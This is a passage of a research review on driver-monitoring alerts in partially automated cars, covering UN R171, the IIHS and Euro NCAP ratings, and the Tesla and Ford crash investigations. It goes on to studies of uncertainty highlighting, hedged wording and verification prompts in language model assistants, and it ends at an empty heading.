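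Mütze argues that the five-second limit for assisted driving is too long, citing a 2006 study in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's separate distraction warning for ordinary driving has a limit of 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, which can rise to five only in exceptional situations. The limit is therefore stricter for ordinary driving than for assisted driving, when drivers have more reason to think they can look away.

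That separate warning is now compulsory in all new cars sold in the EU, according to *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026). But Mütze says the minimum rules require cars to detect only long looks towards the lap or feet, so a car can miss a driver looking at a phone mounted on the dashboard. Regulation No. 171 closes that gap for assisted driving by not counting the dashboard as part of the driver's view of the road.

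Euro NCAP also tries to limit unnecessary alerts. Its staff drive each car on public roads and note irrelevant warnings, and it may withhold points for a feature that drivers would find seriously unacceptable. A driver must not be able to turn monitoring off with a single quick press of a button or adjust its sensitivity. This restriction makes it harder for irritated drivers to disable the system, while the possible loss of points gives manufacturers a reason not to irritate them.

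The first major revision of Regulation No. 171 allowed cars to start manoeuvres themselves and to omit requests to hold the wheel (UNECE, *UN R171*, 2024). It became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). A second revision has since been adopted (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). It covers manoeuvres started by the car away from motorways and while the driver's hands are off the wheel (UNECE, *UN R171*, 2026). It also strengthens driver monitoring and changes the warning rules, so cars approved under it may not follow the 2024 timings.

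Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but objected that the new features bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the task force's chair replied that each revision adds new uses and isn't meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. That explains the frequent revisions but doesn't address whether anyone had evaluated the earlier versions.

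ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) objects that the main safeguard for hands-free driving is a check on where the driver is looking, which can't establish that they are ready to act. The objection is sound for current sensors. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, though, since a daydreaming driver can do that too.

### How individual cars differ

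In March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Manufacturers were already changing some of the systems through software updates, so cars on sale in 2026 may behave differently.

Lexus's Teammate was the only acceptable system. When a test driver looked away and held a phone-sized foam block in both hands, Teammate gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Lexus offered another assistance system on the same model, the LS, that took no emergency action if the driver ignored its warnings.

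General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system to meet all of IIHS's emergency requirements, which are to slow the car, call for help and lock the driver out. It also met the timing requirements for alerts, but was rated only marginal overall. It could change lanes without driver input, and it switched off lane centring when the driver corrected the steering. IIHS objects to both because it wants drivers to stay physically involved, which it regards as a way to keep their minds from wandering. Keeping drivers involved is an indirect way to address inattention that cameras can't detect.

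Ford's systems came closest to meeting the requirements for driver monitoring. They issued an alert immediately when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with the foam block. The Fords also met the alert-timing requirements, but their overall ratings were poor. IIHS also assesses other criteria, such as whether the automation will run while the driver is unbelted or automatic emergency braking is off.

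Safety organisations can rate the same car very differently. In 2024, IIHS rated the Mercedes-Benz C-Class poor and noted that it had no driver-monitoring camera. That same year, Euro NCAP graded it "Very Good" and praised its ability to move to the hard shoulder and stop if the driver was unresponsive. The European and American versions may differ, but the organisations also use different criteria. Euro NCAP gives credit for how well the car drives and handles an emergency, while IIHS rates only the safeguards. A high grade for assisted driving therefore doesn't guarantee that a car detects inattention well.

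More recent gradings also vary widely. Awan (2025) reports that Euro NCAP rated the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X "very good" in July 2025, while the Tesla Model S and Volvo EX30 did worse in key areas.

### Inattention as a sign of over-trust

Driver monitoring systems use the driver's eyes and hands to estimate how much the driver is relying on the car, and then respond. They usually skip the middle steps of the calibration loop, which concern how reliable the car is in the current situation. For example, the five-second limit in the 2024 text of Regulation No. 171 is the same on an empty motorway as beside roadworks with confusing lane markings.

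Inattention is also an imperfect sign of over-trust. A driver who turns round because a child is crying gets an alert, even if they understand the car's limits. The system doesn't alert a driver who watches the road closely but wrongly expects the car to brake for a stopped lorry.

Drivers have to keep supervising even when the automation seems reliable, because these systems can't always detect their own limits and the driver is the backup for failures the car doesn't detect in advance. Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to document any declared limit that the car can't detect and to justify why it is safe. An estimate of reliability would therefore be more useful for tightening the limit on inattention in difficult conditions than for loosening it in easy ones.

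### Stricter limits where the automation is weak

A simple calculation shows what a stricter limit could achieve. If a car needs the driver to step in λ times per second on average, the chance that it will need them during a glance of T seconds is about:

Risk per glance ≈ λ × T

Suppose the car needs the driver's help once an hour on a clear motorway but once every five minutes in roadworks. The chance that it needs help during a five-second glance away from the road is then 0.14% on the motorway and 1.7% in the roadworks. Limiting glances to two seconds in the roadworks would reduce the risk per glance there to at most 0.7%.

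Bringing the risk down to the motorway level would require a limit of about 0.4 seconds, which is too short to check a mirror properly. A stricter timer therefore can't fully make up for automation that is 12 times less reliable. The car would also need to warn the driver before the roadworks or hand back control with enough notice.

A variable limit would cause fewer unnecessary alerts than a two-second limit everywhere. If roadworks made up 5% of a trip and the driver glanced away equally often throughout, the variable limit would add only a twentieth as many alerts as the two-second limit. It could also help drivers learn when the automation is performing poorly, through a message such as "Roadworks ahead: watch the road". An alert that always comes after five seconds shows only that they have looked away for too long.

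The drawback, as with any triggered cue, is that drivers might take the normal limit as a sign that all is well.

Regulation No. 171 requires cars to tell the driver, with suitable notice, when they detect that they are approaching one of their limits. Cars therefore already have some of the information they would need to shorten the time allowed for looking away at that point. Neither the regulation nor IIHS requires them to do this. IIHS reported no such feature in the 14 systems it tested, though it didn't design its tests to find one.

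Some cars with hands-free systems partly match the supervision they require to the automation's ability. They let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways but require hands on the wheel on other roads, which are harder for the automation. However, this requirement depends only on the type of road and doesn't change with how well the automation is performing at that moment.

Euro NCAP has announced that cars must adjust the sensitivity of their assistance systems to the driver's state to earn its highest ratings. In the 2026 tests, a car can earn credit for warning of a collision or braking earlier when the driver is looking away. It must make this change within a second of the driver continuously looking away. The early warning is well targeted because it depends on both an inattentive driver and a specific danger. A driver who is already watching the car in front gains less from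 it and may find it annoying.

Regulation No. 171 also restricts the automation when the driver is inattentive. For example, a car may not begin a lane change while it is warning the driver to pay attention. Limiting what the car does narrows the gap between how much the driver relies on it and how reliable it is, whether or not the driver responds.

### Cabin cameras and privacy

Many drivers dislike having a camera pointed at them, a complaint reflected in the title of Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* (2026). Drivers who cover the lens can't use the automation, because Regulation No. 171 allows the system to start only if it can monitor the driver.

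The alert sequence needs very little data. The car has to track where the driver is looking and how long they have been looking away, and for a lockout it has to count automatic stops during the current drive. It can do this without identifying the driver, saving video or sending anything to the manufacturer. A system that learned how much a particular driver tends to over-rely on the automation would need to keep records for much longer, so calibrating better to each driver would somewhat reduce their privacy.

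The second revision of Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the authorities and to supply regular data on how their systems perform. A record of where the driver was looking before a crash would help safety investigators judge whether the alerts worked, though the reports need not include pictures of the driver's face. The regulation also requires manufacturers to give drivers free information about managing their privacy while using the system.

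## What attention alerts have changed in drivers' behaviour

Attention alerts in partially automated cars are meant to make drivers respond, keep them more attentive afterwards, and so prevent crashes. Achieving one of these aims doesn't guarantee the next. For example, a driver can silence an alert by nudging the steering wheel and go straight back to their phone.

The most detailed evidence comes from two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras for a month. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, the central screen flashed a light and showed a message to turn the wheel slightly.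 If the driver still did nothing, the car added tones, then slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

### Responding to the alert

The volunteers drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 alerts, or one every 3.2 miles. They ended 98% of them at the first, silent stage. When both hands were off the wheel, they took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back. Over the month, they received more alerts but let fewer of them escalate:

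| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

This is strong evidence that drivers respond to such alerts, though the 14 volunteers, 12 of them men, may not be typical. It is less clear what the response means, because in about half of the first-stage alerts the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Nudging the wheel in those cases showed that the driver knew how to trigger the sensor, but it was weak evidence of whether they had been watching the road.

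Escalated alerts have the same problem. Where the cameras showed the driver's hands, at least one was on the wheel before 67% of these alerts and at the start of eight of the nine that ended in a lockout. Some drivers may have been holding the wheel too lightly and missed the message on the screen, although Mueller and colleagues treat lockouts as a sign of prolonged inattention. Distraction probably also contributed, because drivers spent about 49% of the ten seconds before an escalated alert on activities unrelated to driving, compared with 26% before an alert that didn't escalate.

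The first-stage alert also made drivers look at the road less, because they were reading the central screen. They looked at the road 77% of the time before the alert, 56% during it and 74% afterwards.

Every car used the same sequence of alerts, so the study can't show which step worked best. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Politis, Brewster and Pollick in which drivers were more likely to respond to alerts that combined several signals, such as light, sound and vibration. That finding supports adding a tone when the driver is looking away from the screen, but it is about whether drivers respond to an alert, not how long they stay attentive.

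### Attention between alerts

Drivers' behaviour around the alerts got worse during the month. From the first week to the fourth, the share of time with no hands on the wheel, measured from ten seconds before a first-stage alert to ten seconds after it, rose by 33 percentage points. Time spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine points, and so did time looking down or over the shoulder. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

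Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the alerts escalated, and began to take shorter but more frequent breaks from supervising. Whether that is an improvement depends on the total time they spend inattentive, which can fall even if the number of lapses doubles. Ten lapses of 20 seconds add up to 200 seconds, while 20 lapses of eight seconds add up to 160. Long lapses are also more dangerous than short ones. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value.

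The study can't settle the matter because the researchers analysed only the periods around alerts, not whole trips, and had no group that drove without alerts. Drivers were getting used to the car and Autopilot while learning its alerts, and without the alerts they might have become even less attentive.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the other study, compared automated driving with manual driving. Its 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel. The researchers divided them into three groups according to the software in their car. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In the first two groups, these activities became more common in the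 second half of the month. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

Comparing the groups can't show whether Volvo's updated attention reminders helped, had no effect or did harm. Only the third group's cars had the update, but by then the researchers had also begun recruiting only people who did a lot of motorway driving, where Pilot Assist works best. These drivers may have had more reason to trust it from the first day.

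IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a similar pattern in an earlier study with the same Volvo system. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that reminders based on the steering wheel don't keep drivers as attentive as they are when driving manually. They provide almost no evidence of how much attention the reminders preserve, because measuring that would require comparing these cars with ones that have weaker reminders or none.

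### What lockouts add

Four of the 14 Tesla drivers were locked out of Autopilot, a total of 16 times. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one, which Mueller and colleagues see as evidence that lockouts deter misuse. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the fall mostly reflects a change in that person's behaviour. Three of the four drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on within about five minutes, two of them after just two seconds, which suggests that they hadn't seen or hadn't understood the lockout message.

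Lockouts may motivate drivers more than reminders do. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which regular users of partial automation found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. This would explain why the Tesla drivers tolerated more reminders while avoiding escalation. The design may also have a weakness, since drivers can receive any number of alerts without facing a lockout if they end each one at the first stage.

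Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could escalate sooner for drivers who keep triggering alerts, but no car in the study did this. A good test would randomly assign drivers to cars with or without lockouts, or to cars with fixed or adaptive alerts, and measure their attention throughout the trip.

### Tesla's recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated whether the safeguards in Tesla's Autopilot kept drivers attentive. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal.

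For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten seconds in 19. In 82% of a set of 135 crashes, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for showing attentiveness. NHTSA concluded that a "weak driver engagement system" had left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

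These findings show that drivers can do what an alert system requires and still fail to see a lorry in front of them. The findings can't be used to work out how many crashes the alerts prevented, because investigators only examine crashes that happened.

Some drivers also lose track of whether the automation is on. NHTSA found 111 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident while the speed control stayed on. Of the 55 it studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering was switched off, so a reminder that waits several seconds could easily be too late. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes a recent crash in which Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, bent down to pick up a phone, mistakenly believing that his Tesla was driving itself, and hit oncoming traffic.

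In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in order to change Autopilot's controls. As NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes it, the update had five parts:

- larger attention messages, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and other controls away from motorways
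- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore alerts
- an optional way to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, to reduce confusion about which functions are on

By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records that the agency began investigating whether the update works in April 2024. The agency had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars, including nine frontal ones. When its engineers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. On cars already on the road, the one-pull option was off by default, and drivers could change the setting even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after releasing it.

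There were nine frontal crashes in less than five months, compared with the 68 NHTSA counted in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 26 over the same length of time. This is weak evidence of progress because the count of nine was preliminary, cars received the update at different times, and neither figure is adjusted for how far people drove on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which a fair comparison needs. It also asked for the number of steering-wheel warnings, though the month-long Tesla study shows why those would be hard to interpret. More warnings could mean a stricter system, less attentive drivers, or drivers who have learned to rely on the first warning.

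It is unclear whether that inquiry has concluded. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the government to act on inattentive Tesla drivers, citing an NBC News report on 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed, the condition in which its engineers had found no difference two years earlier. The videos suggest that some drivers still get past the monitoring, deliberately or not, but the footage can't show how common this is because people choose what to film and post.

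NHTSA also has two open investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires driver supervision. One concerns its performance in poor visibility and the other its traffic violations. Neither examines the recall, and the 2024 inquiry into the recall excluded Full Self-Driving. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths in crashes where one of the two systems was reportedly on. That doesn't establish that either system, or the driver's trust in it, was to blame, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to find out.

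### Crashes with eye-tracking cameras

Much of the evidence on Autopilot concerns steering-wheel alerts. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain motorways, uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, examines two crashes that happened despite this check.

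In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary car and killed its driver. More than five minutes before the crash, the Ford had twice alerted its driver to hold the wheel, and the driver had done so within two seconds. It gave two more alerts, 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash, because the driver was looking away from the road. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the navigation screen for four seconds in total and at the road for one, in glances of 0.4 seconds or less. Each glance at the road reset the timer for the next alert, and the system classed the driver as attentive.

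A week later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, killing both their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and had received an alert 26 seconds before the crash. After the alert, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead, but the driver was probably looking at a phone held near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated that position, the system counted looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

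The NTSB named over-reliance on the automation as part of the probable cause of both crashes. The evidence for this is clearer in San Antonio, where the driver was sober and the car had recorded the driver repeatedly glancing away from the road. In Philadelphia, alcohol and speed make it harder to tell how much over-reliance contributed.

The San Antonio crash also shows that an attention alert doesn't inform drivers of the car's limits. Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a vehicle it had never detected moving, to avoid braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual didn't mention this limit. An alert could make the driver look back at the road for a moment, but it gave the driver no reason to expect less of the car at that speed.

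The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short glances away from the road and distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object in front of it. It also recommended that NHTSA require similar abilities in all new cars with partial automation. The NTSB considers designs that keep drivers engaged a stronger approach than warnings. It cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the automation, which kept the car less precisely in its lane.

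Evidence that any of these alerts reduces crashes is very weak, partly because the records are poor. Tesla mostly receives automatic reports of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. Researchers can't compare crash rates between cars with different alerts because so many crashes are missing from the records and there are no reliable mileage figures.

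Opinion surveys can't fill that gap. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the main cause of road safety problems. The brake manufacturer Brembo paid for the survey, which measures professional concern, not the number of crashes.

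### Whether alerts make drivers switch systems off

People often complain that attention alerts annoy drivers into switching off useful systems. The Tesla drivers had some reason to be annoyed. If about half the alerts came when they already had a hand on the wheel, they received one such alert roughly every six miles.

The volunteers don't seem to have given up on Autopilot, however. First-stage alerts rose by 39% in total from the first week to the fourth, but by only 26% per mile. Dividing 1.39 by 1.26 suggests that they drove about 10% more miles on Autopilot in the last week than in the first. This estimate is rough because the published rates adjust for differences between drivers. The volunteers also had the cars for just a month, so the study can't show whether owners lose patience later.

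How much safety a driver loses by switching a system off depends on the system. Mueller and colleagues describe partial automation as a convenience whose safety benefits are still unproven, whereas automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings prevent certain kinds of crash. A driver who stops using Autopilot because of its reminders loses some comfort but may well pay more attention to the road, since the Volvo drivers were less distracted when driving manually. Turning off emergency braking because of false alarms removes protection against crashes. Designers therefore have more reason to worry about disuse when an irritating alert belongs to a crash-prevention system, or when drivers can silence the alert only by turning off such a system as well.

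## Uncertainty highlighting and verification prompts in language model assistants

A language model assistant usually can't detect whether its user has compared an answer with another source, whereas a car can detect whether its driver is watching the road. Most of the assistant's cues therefore describe the answer and don't respond to what the user does.

### Six ways to show doubt

Suppose someone asks an assistant which of two SUVs has more cargo space for its length, a task that Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) used in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. The assistant recommends the wrong car because it has the wrong cargo figure for one of them. It could show doubt in several ways:

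| Cue | What the shopper might see | What the shopper still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but it seems to be the GMC" | Which part of the answer is doubtful |
| Numerical confidence | "Confidence: 60%" | Which part is doubtful, and whether 60% is good enough |
| Uncertainty highlighting | The cargo figure in red | What is wrong with the figure |
| Link to a source | A link to the manufacturer's page | Whether the page supports the answer |
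| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" under every answer | Whether this answer is one of the mistakes |
| Verification prompt | "This figure may be for the seats up. Check the figure for the seats down." | The correct figure |

Hedges, percentages and highlights all require an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A hedge puts a low estimate into words, and a percentage gives the number itself. Highlighting requires a separate estimate for each word or figure, and a threshold below which the assistant colours it. A link requires a relevant page, while a standing disclaimer requires neither a page nor an estimate. Because the disclaimer is the same on every answer, it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

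A prompt to check a specific claim is the hardest to produce because the program has to split the answer into claims, estimate which one is most likely to be wrong, and find somewhere the user can check it. But the user can follow such a prompt straight away.

### Improbable words and words that need changing

The easiest way to choose what to highlight is to use the probability the model computed for each token. But a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to continue. If a variable needs a name, and "total", "count" and "result" would all do, each might have a probability of about a third. A program that highlights improbable tokens would then colour whichever name the model chose, although none of them is a mistake. The model can also give a high probability to tokens that introduce a bug, and the program would leave them unmarked.

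A programmer would find a token's edit probability more useful than its generation probability. Edit probability is the chance that a person will have to change or delete the token to make the code work. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared highlighting based on each probability, using code from Codex, an OpenAI model of the time.

To estimate edit probabilities, the researchers asked nine programmers to correct Codex's solutions to a set of short tasks, with six people working on each task. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. For the highlighting based on generation probability, they marked tokens with a probability below 0.694. This threshold coloured almost the same amount of text as the edit-based highlighting (205 characters compared with 203).

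The two methods marked very different parts of the code. In one task, the code had to convert a number to base 7, but it added an unnecessary "0" to every result. Highlighting by edit probability marked only that "0", while highlighting by generation probability marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

Another 30 programmers then did three tasks each, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none. They had up to ten minutes per task.

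| Average per task | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit highlights than with highlights on improbable tokens, but their advantage over programmers with no highlights was not significant (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hid part of the difference, since 44% of people with edit highlights ran out of time, compared with 70% in each of the other conditions. The differences in tests passed were not significant.

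Edit highlights made people reject more of the code that was likely to be wrong. People left 54% of those tokens unchanged without highlights and 35% with them. The published averages imply that people kept about 87% of the remaining code either way, so they don't seem to have rejected more of the good code. Highlighting improbable tokens had little effect even on the tokens it marked. People kept 74% of them, compared with 77% without highlights.

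These edit highlights were close to an answer key because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A product would have to predict edits to code nobody has seen before. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on records of programmers' past edits, but their experiment doesn't show how accurate that model's predictions would be.

Good highlights may also give people too much confidence in everything left unmarked. In the base 7 task, deleting the extra "0" made the code pass the tests, but it still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted code with that error, a share similar to that in the other groups. Those three took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 and 9.1 for people who made the same mistake in the other conditions. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that they stopped looking sooner.

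In interviews, the programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities. They disliked a single score for the whole piece of code, because they would still have to find the bug. Some wanted more than a highlight, because they couldn't tell from it whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the line.

### Coloured figures in AI-assisted search

Spatharioti and colleagues ran their experiments in the spring of 2023 and published them in 2025. In the first, 90 people compared five pairs of SUVs using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. On the four easy comparisons, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the group with the AI tool took roughly half the time. The fifth comparison included a Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. On that comparison, 93% of people with the search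 engine chose the right car, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

The second experiment tested highlighting on 120 people, all of whom had an AI tool. The tool used the older GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 didn't provide token probabilities. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements in red if their probability was 50% or less, and a third group also saw the more probable measurements in green.

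On the hard comparison, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53% of people who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the two easy comparisons was similar in all three groups, so there is no sign that the colours led people to reject right answers.

The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who began by asking the tool to make the whole comparison for them, only two of 19 in the plain-text group asked a meaningful follow-up question on either of the last two comparisons. In the highlighted groups, five of 24 did so when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did when it was likely to be wrong, so about half didn't check a figure shown in red.

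Token probabilities may have worked better here than in code because a car's cargo space has only one correct value. If a model spreads its probability over several values, its answer is probably unreliable. A variable can have many acceptable names, so a low probability is much weaker evidence that the chosen name is wrong.

The researchers also made the colours informative by giving GPT-3 the correct measurements in advance for everything except the first question about the hard comparison. Red therefore coincided with errors far more reliably than it would in ordinary use, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. The experiment shows that people can use well-placed highlights, but not what happens when a model is confident and wrong and the two-colour version would mark the error in green.

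### Hedged wording

A hedge needs no special display, and people may find it easier to understand than a number. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and they chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. Everyone could also search the web.

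In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
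| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges moved both in the same direction, but by amounts that could have been chance.

Because the AI was right on exactly half of the questions, these averages give a rough idea of which answers people stopped accepting:

Right answers accepted ≈ agreement + accuracy − 50%

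Wrong answers accepted ≈ agreement − accuracy + 50%

With first-person hedges, participants accepted about 52% of wrong answers, down from about 67%, and still accepted more than 90% of right answers. These figures are approximate because they are estimates from a statistical model, not simple counts. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the gain in accuracy to less over-reliance on wrong answers.

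This result is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so people couldn't use it to decide which answers to reject. Hedges did lead people to check other sources, and those in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Searching was a good alternative in this experiment, since people with no AI did slightly better than any group that had one.

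The hedges also seem to have made people more careful in general. Even when the assistant's answer had no hedge, the first-person group answered correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 64% in the group that never saw a hedge. With a more accurate assistant, hedges placed this way would mostly lead people to check answers that were already right.

Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

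| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is 40 points. An assistant that switched between them for variety could change how much people relied on it even though its accuracy stayed the same.

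People in Kim and colleagues' experiment agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge, compared with 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Agreement includes cases where people reached the same answer by themselves, which explains part of the difference. The medical answers also came with an explanation and links, which may have outweighed the hedge at the start.

### Three cues compared on the same questions

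*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three cues in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first alone, then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. For the logic questions, the researchers chose advice that was right about half the time.

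One group saw the advice with no cue. For the others, the researchers changed it in one of three ways:

- A disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice reminded people to verify the information.
- Highlighting marked tokens in red if their generation probability was below about 37%, and in pink if it was below about 61%.
- An "implicit answer" gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion, so people had to work it out.

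When people's first answer to a logic question differed from the advice, they accepted it this often:

| Cue | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Acceptance of correct advice also fell, by 14 percentage points with highlighting and 8 with implicit answers, though those drops could have been due to chance. No cue significantly changed the share of questions people ultimately answered correctly.

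Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If q is the share of disagreements in which it is right, highlighting changes the share of good decisions about its advice, in percentage points, by:

Change = 18 × (1 − q) − 14 × q

The result is zero when q is about 56%. If the AI were right in 90% of disagreements and people reacted to highlighting in the same way, they would make about 11 points fewer good decisions. The effect on final answers could be worse, because rejecting wrong advice helps only if the person's own answer is right, and people answered 36% of the logic questions correctly before seeing advice.

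The disclaimer had the best results on these questions, lowering acceptance of wrong advice and raising acceptance of right advice. Bo and colleagues combined the two rates into a ratio, which the disclaimer improved significantly (p = 0.04). But this was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of the ratio across the two tasks, so it may be due to chance. People who saw the disclaimer also spent only slightly more time on the advice than those who didn't, so the timing gives no evidence that they checked it more carefully.

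No participant saw the disclaimer more than four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that alarm fatigue may weaken its effect with long use. The disclaimer also appeared within the advice, where people were more likely to read it than a line of small print at the bottom of the screen.

Highlighting had a different effect on the jar estimates. People still moved their estimates towards the AI's figure, but fewer adopted it completely or almost completely. That share fell from 47% to 30% when the advice would have improved their estimate, and from 32% to 23% when it would not have, though the second drop was only borderline significant. Highlighting therefore discouraged people from adopting good advice at least as much as bad advice.

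These highlights came from generation probabilities, like the code highlights that failed in the earlier experiment, so they may have marked unusual phrasing and missed fluently worded mistakes. People who saw the highlights had an explanation of the colours on every page, but it left out that the colours came from these probabilities.

### Risk warnings tested with a 2026 model

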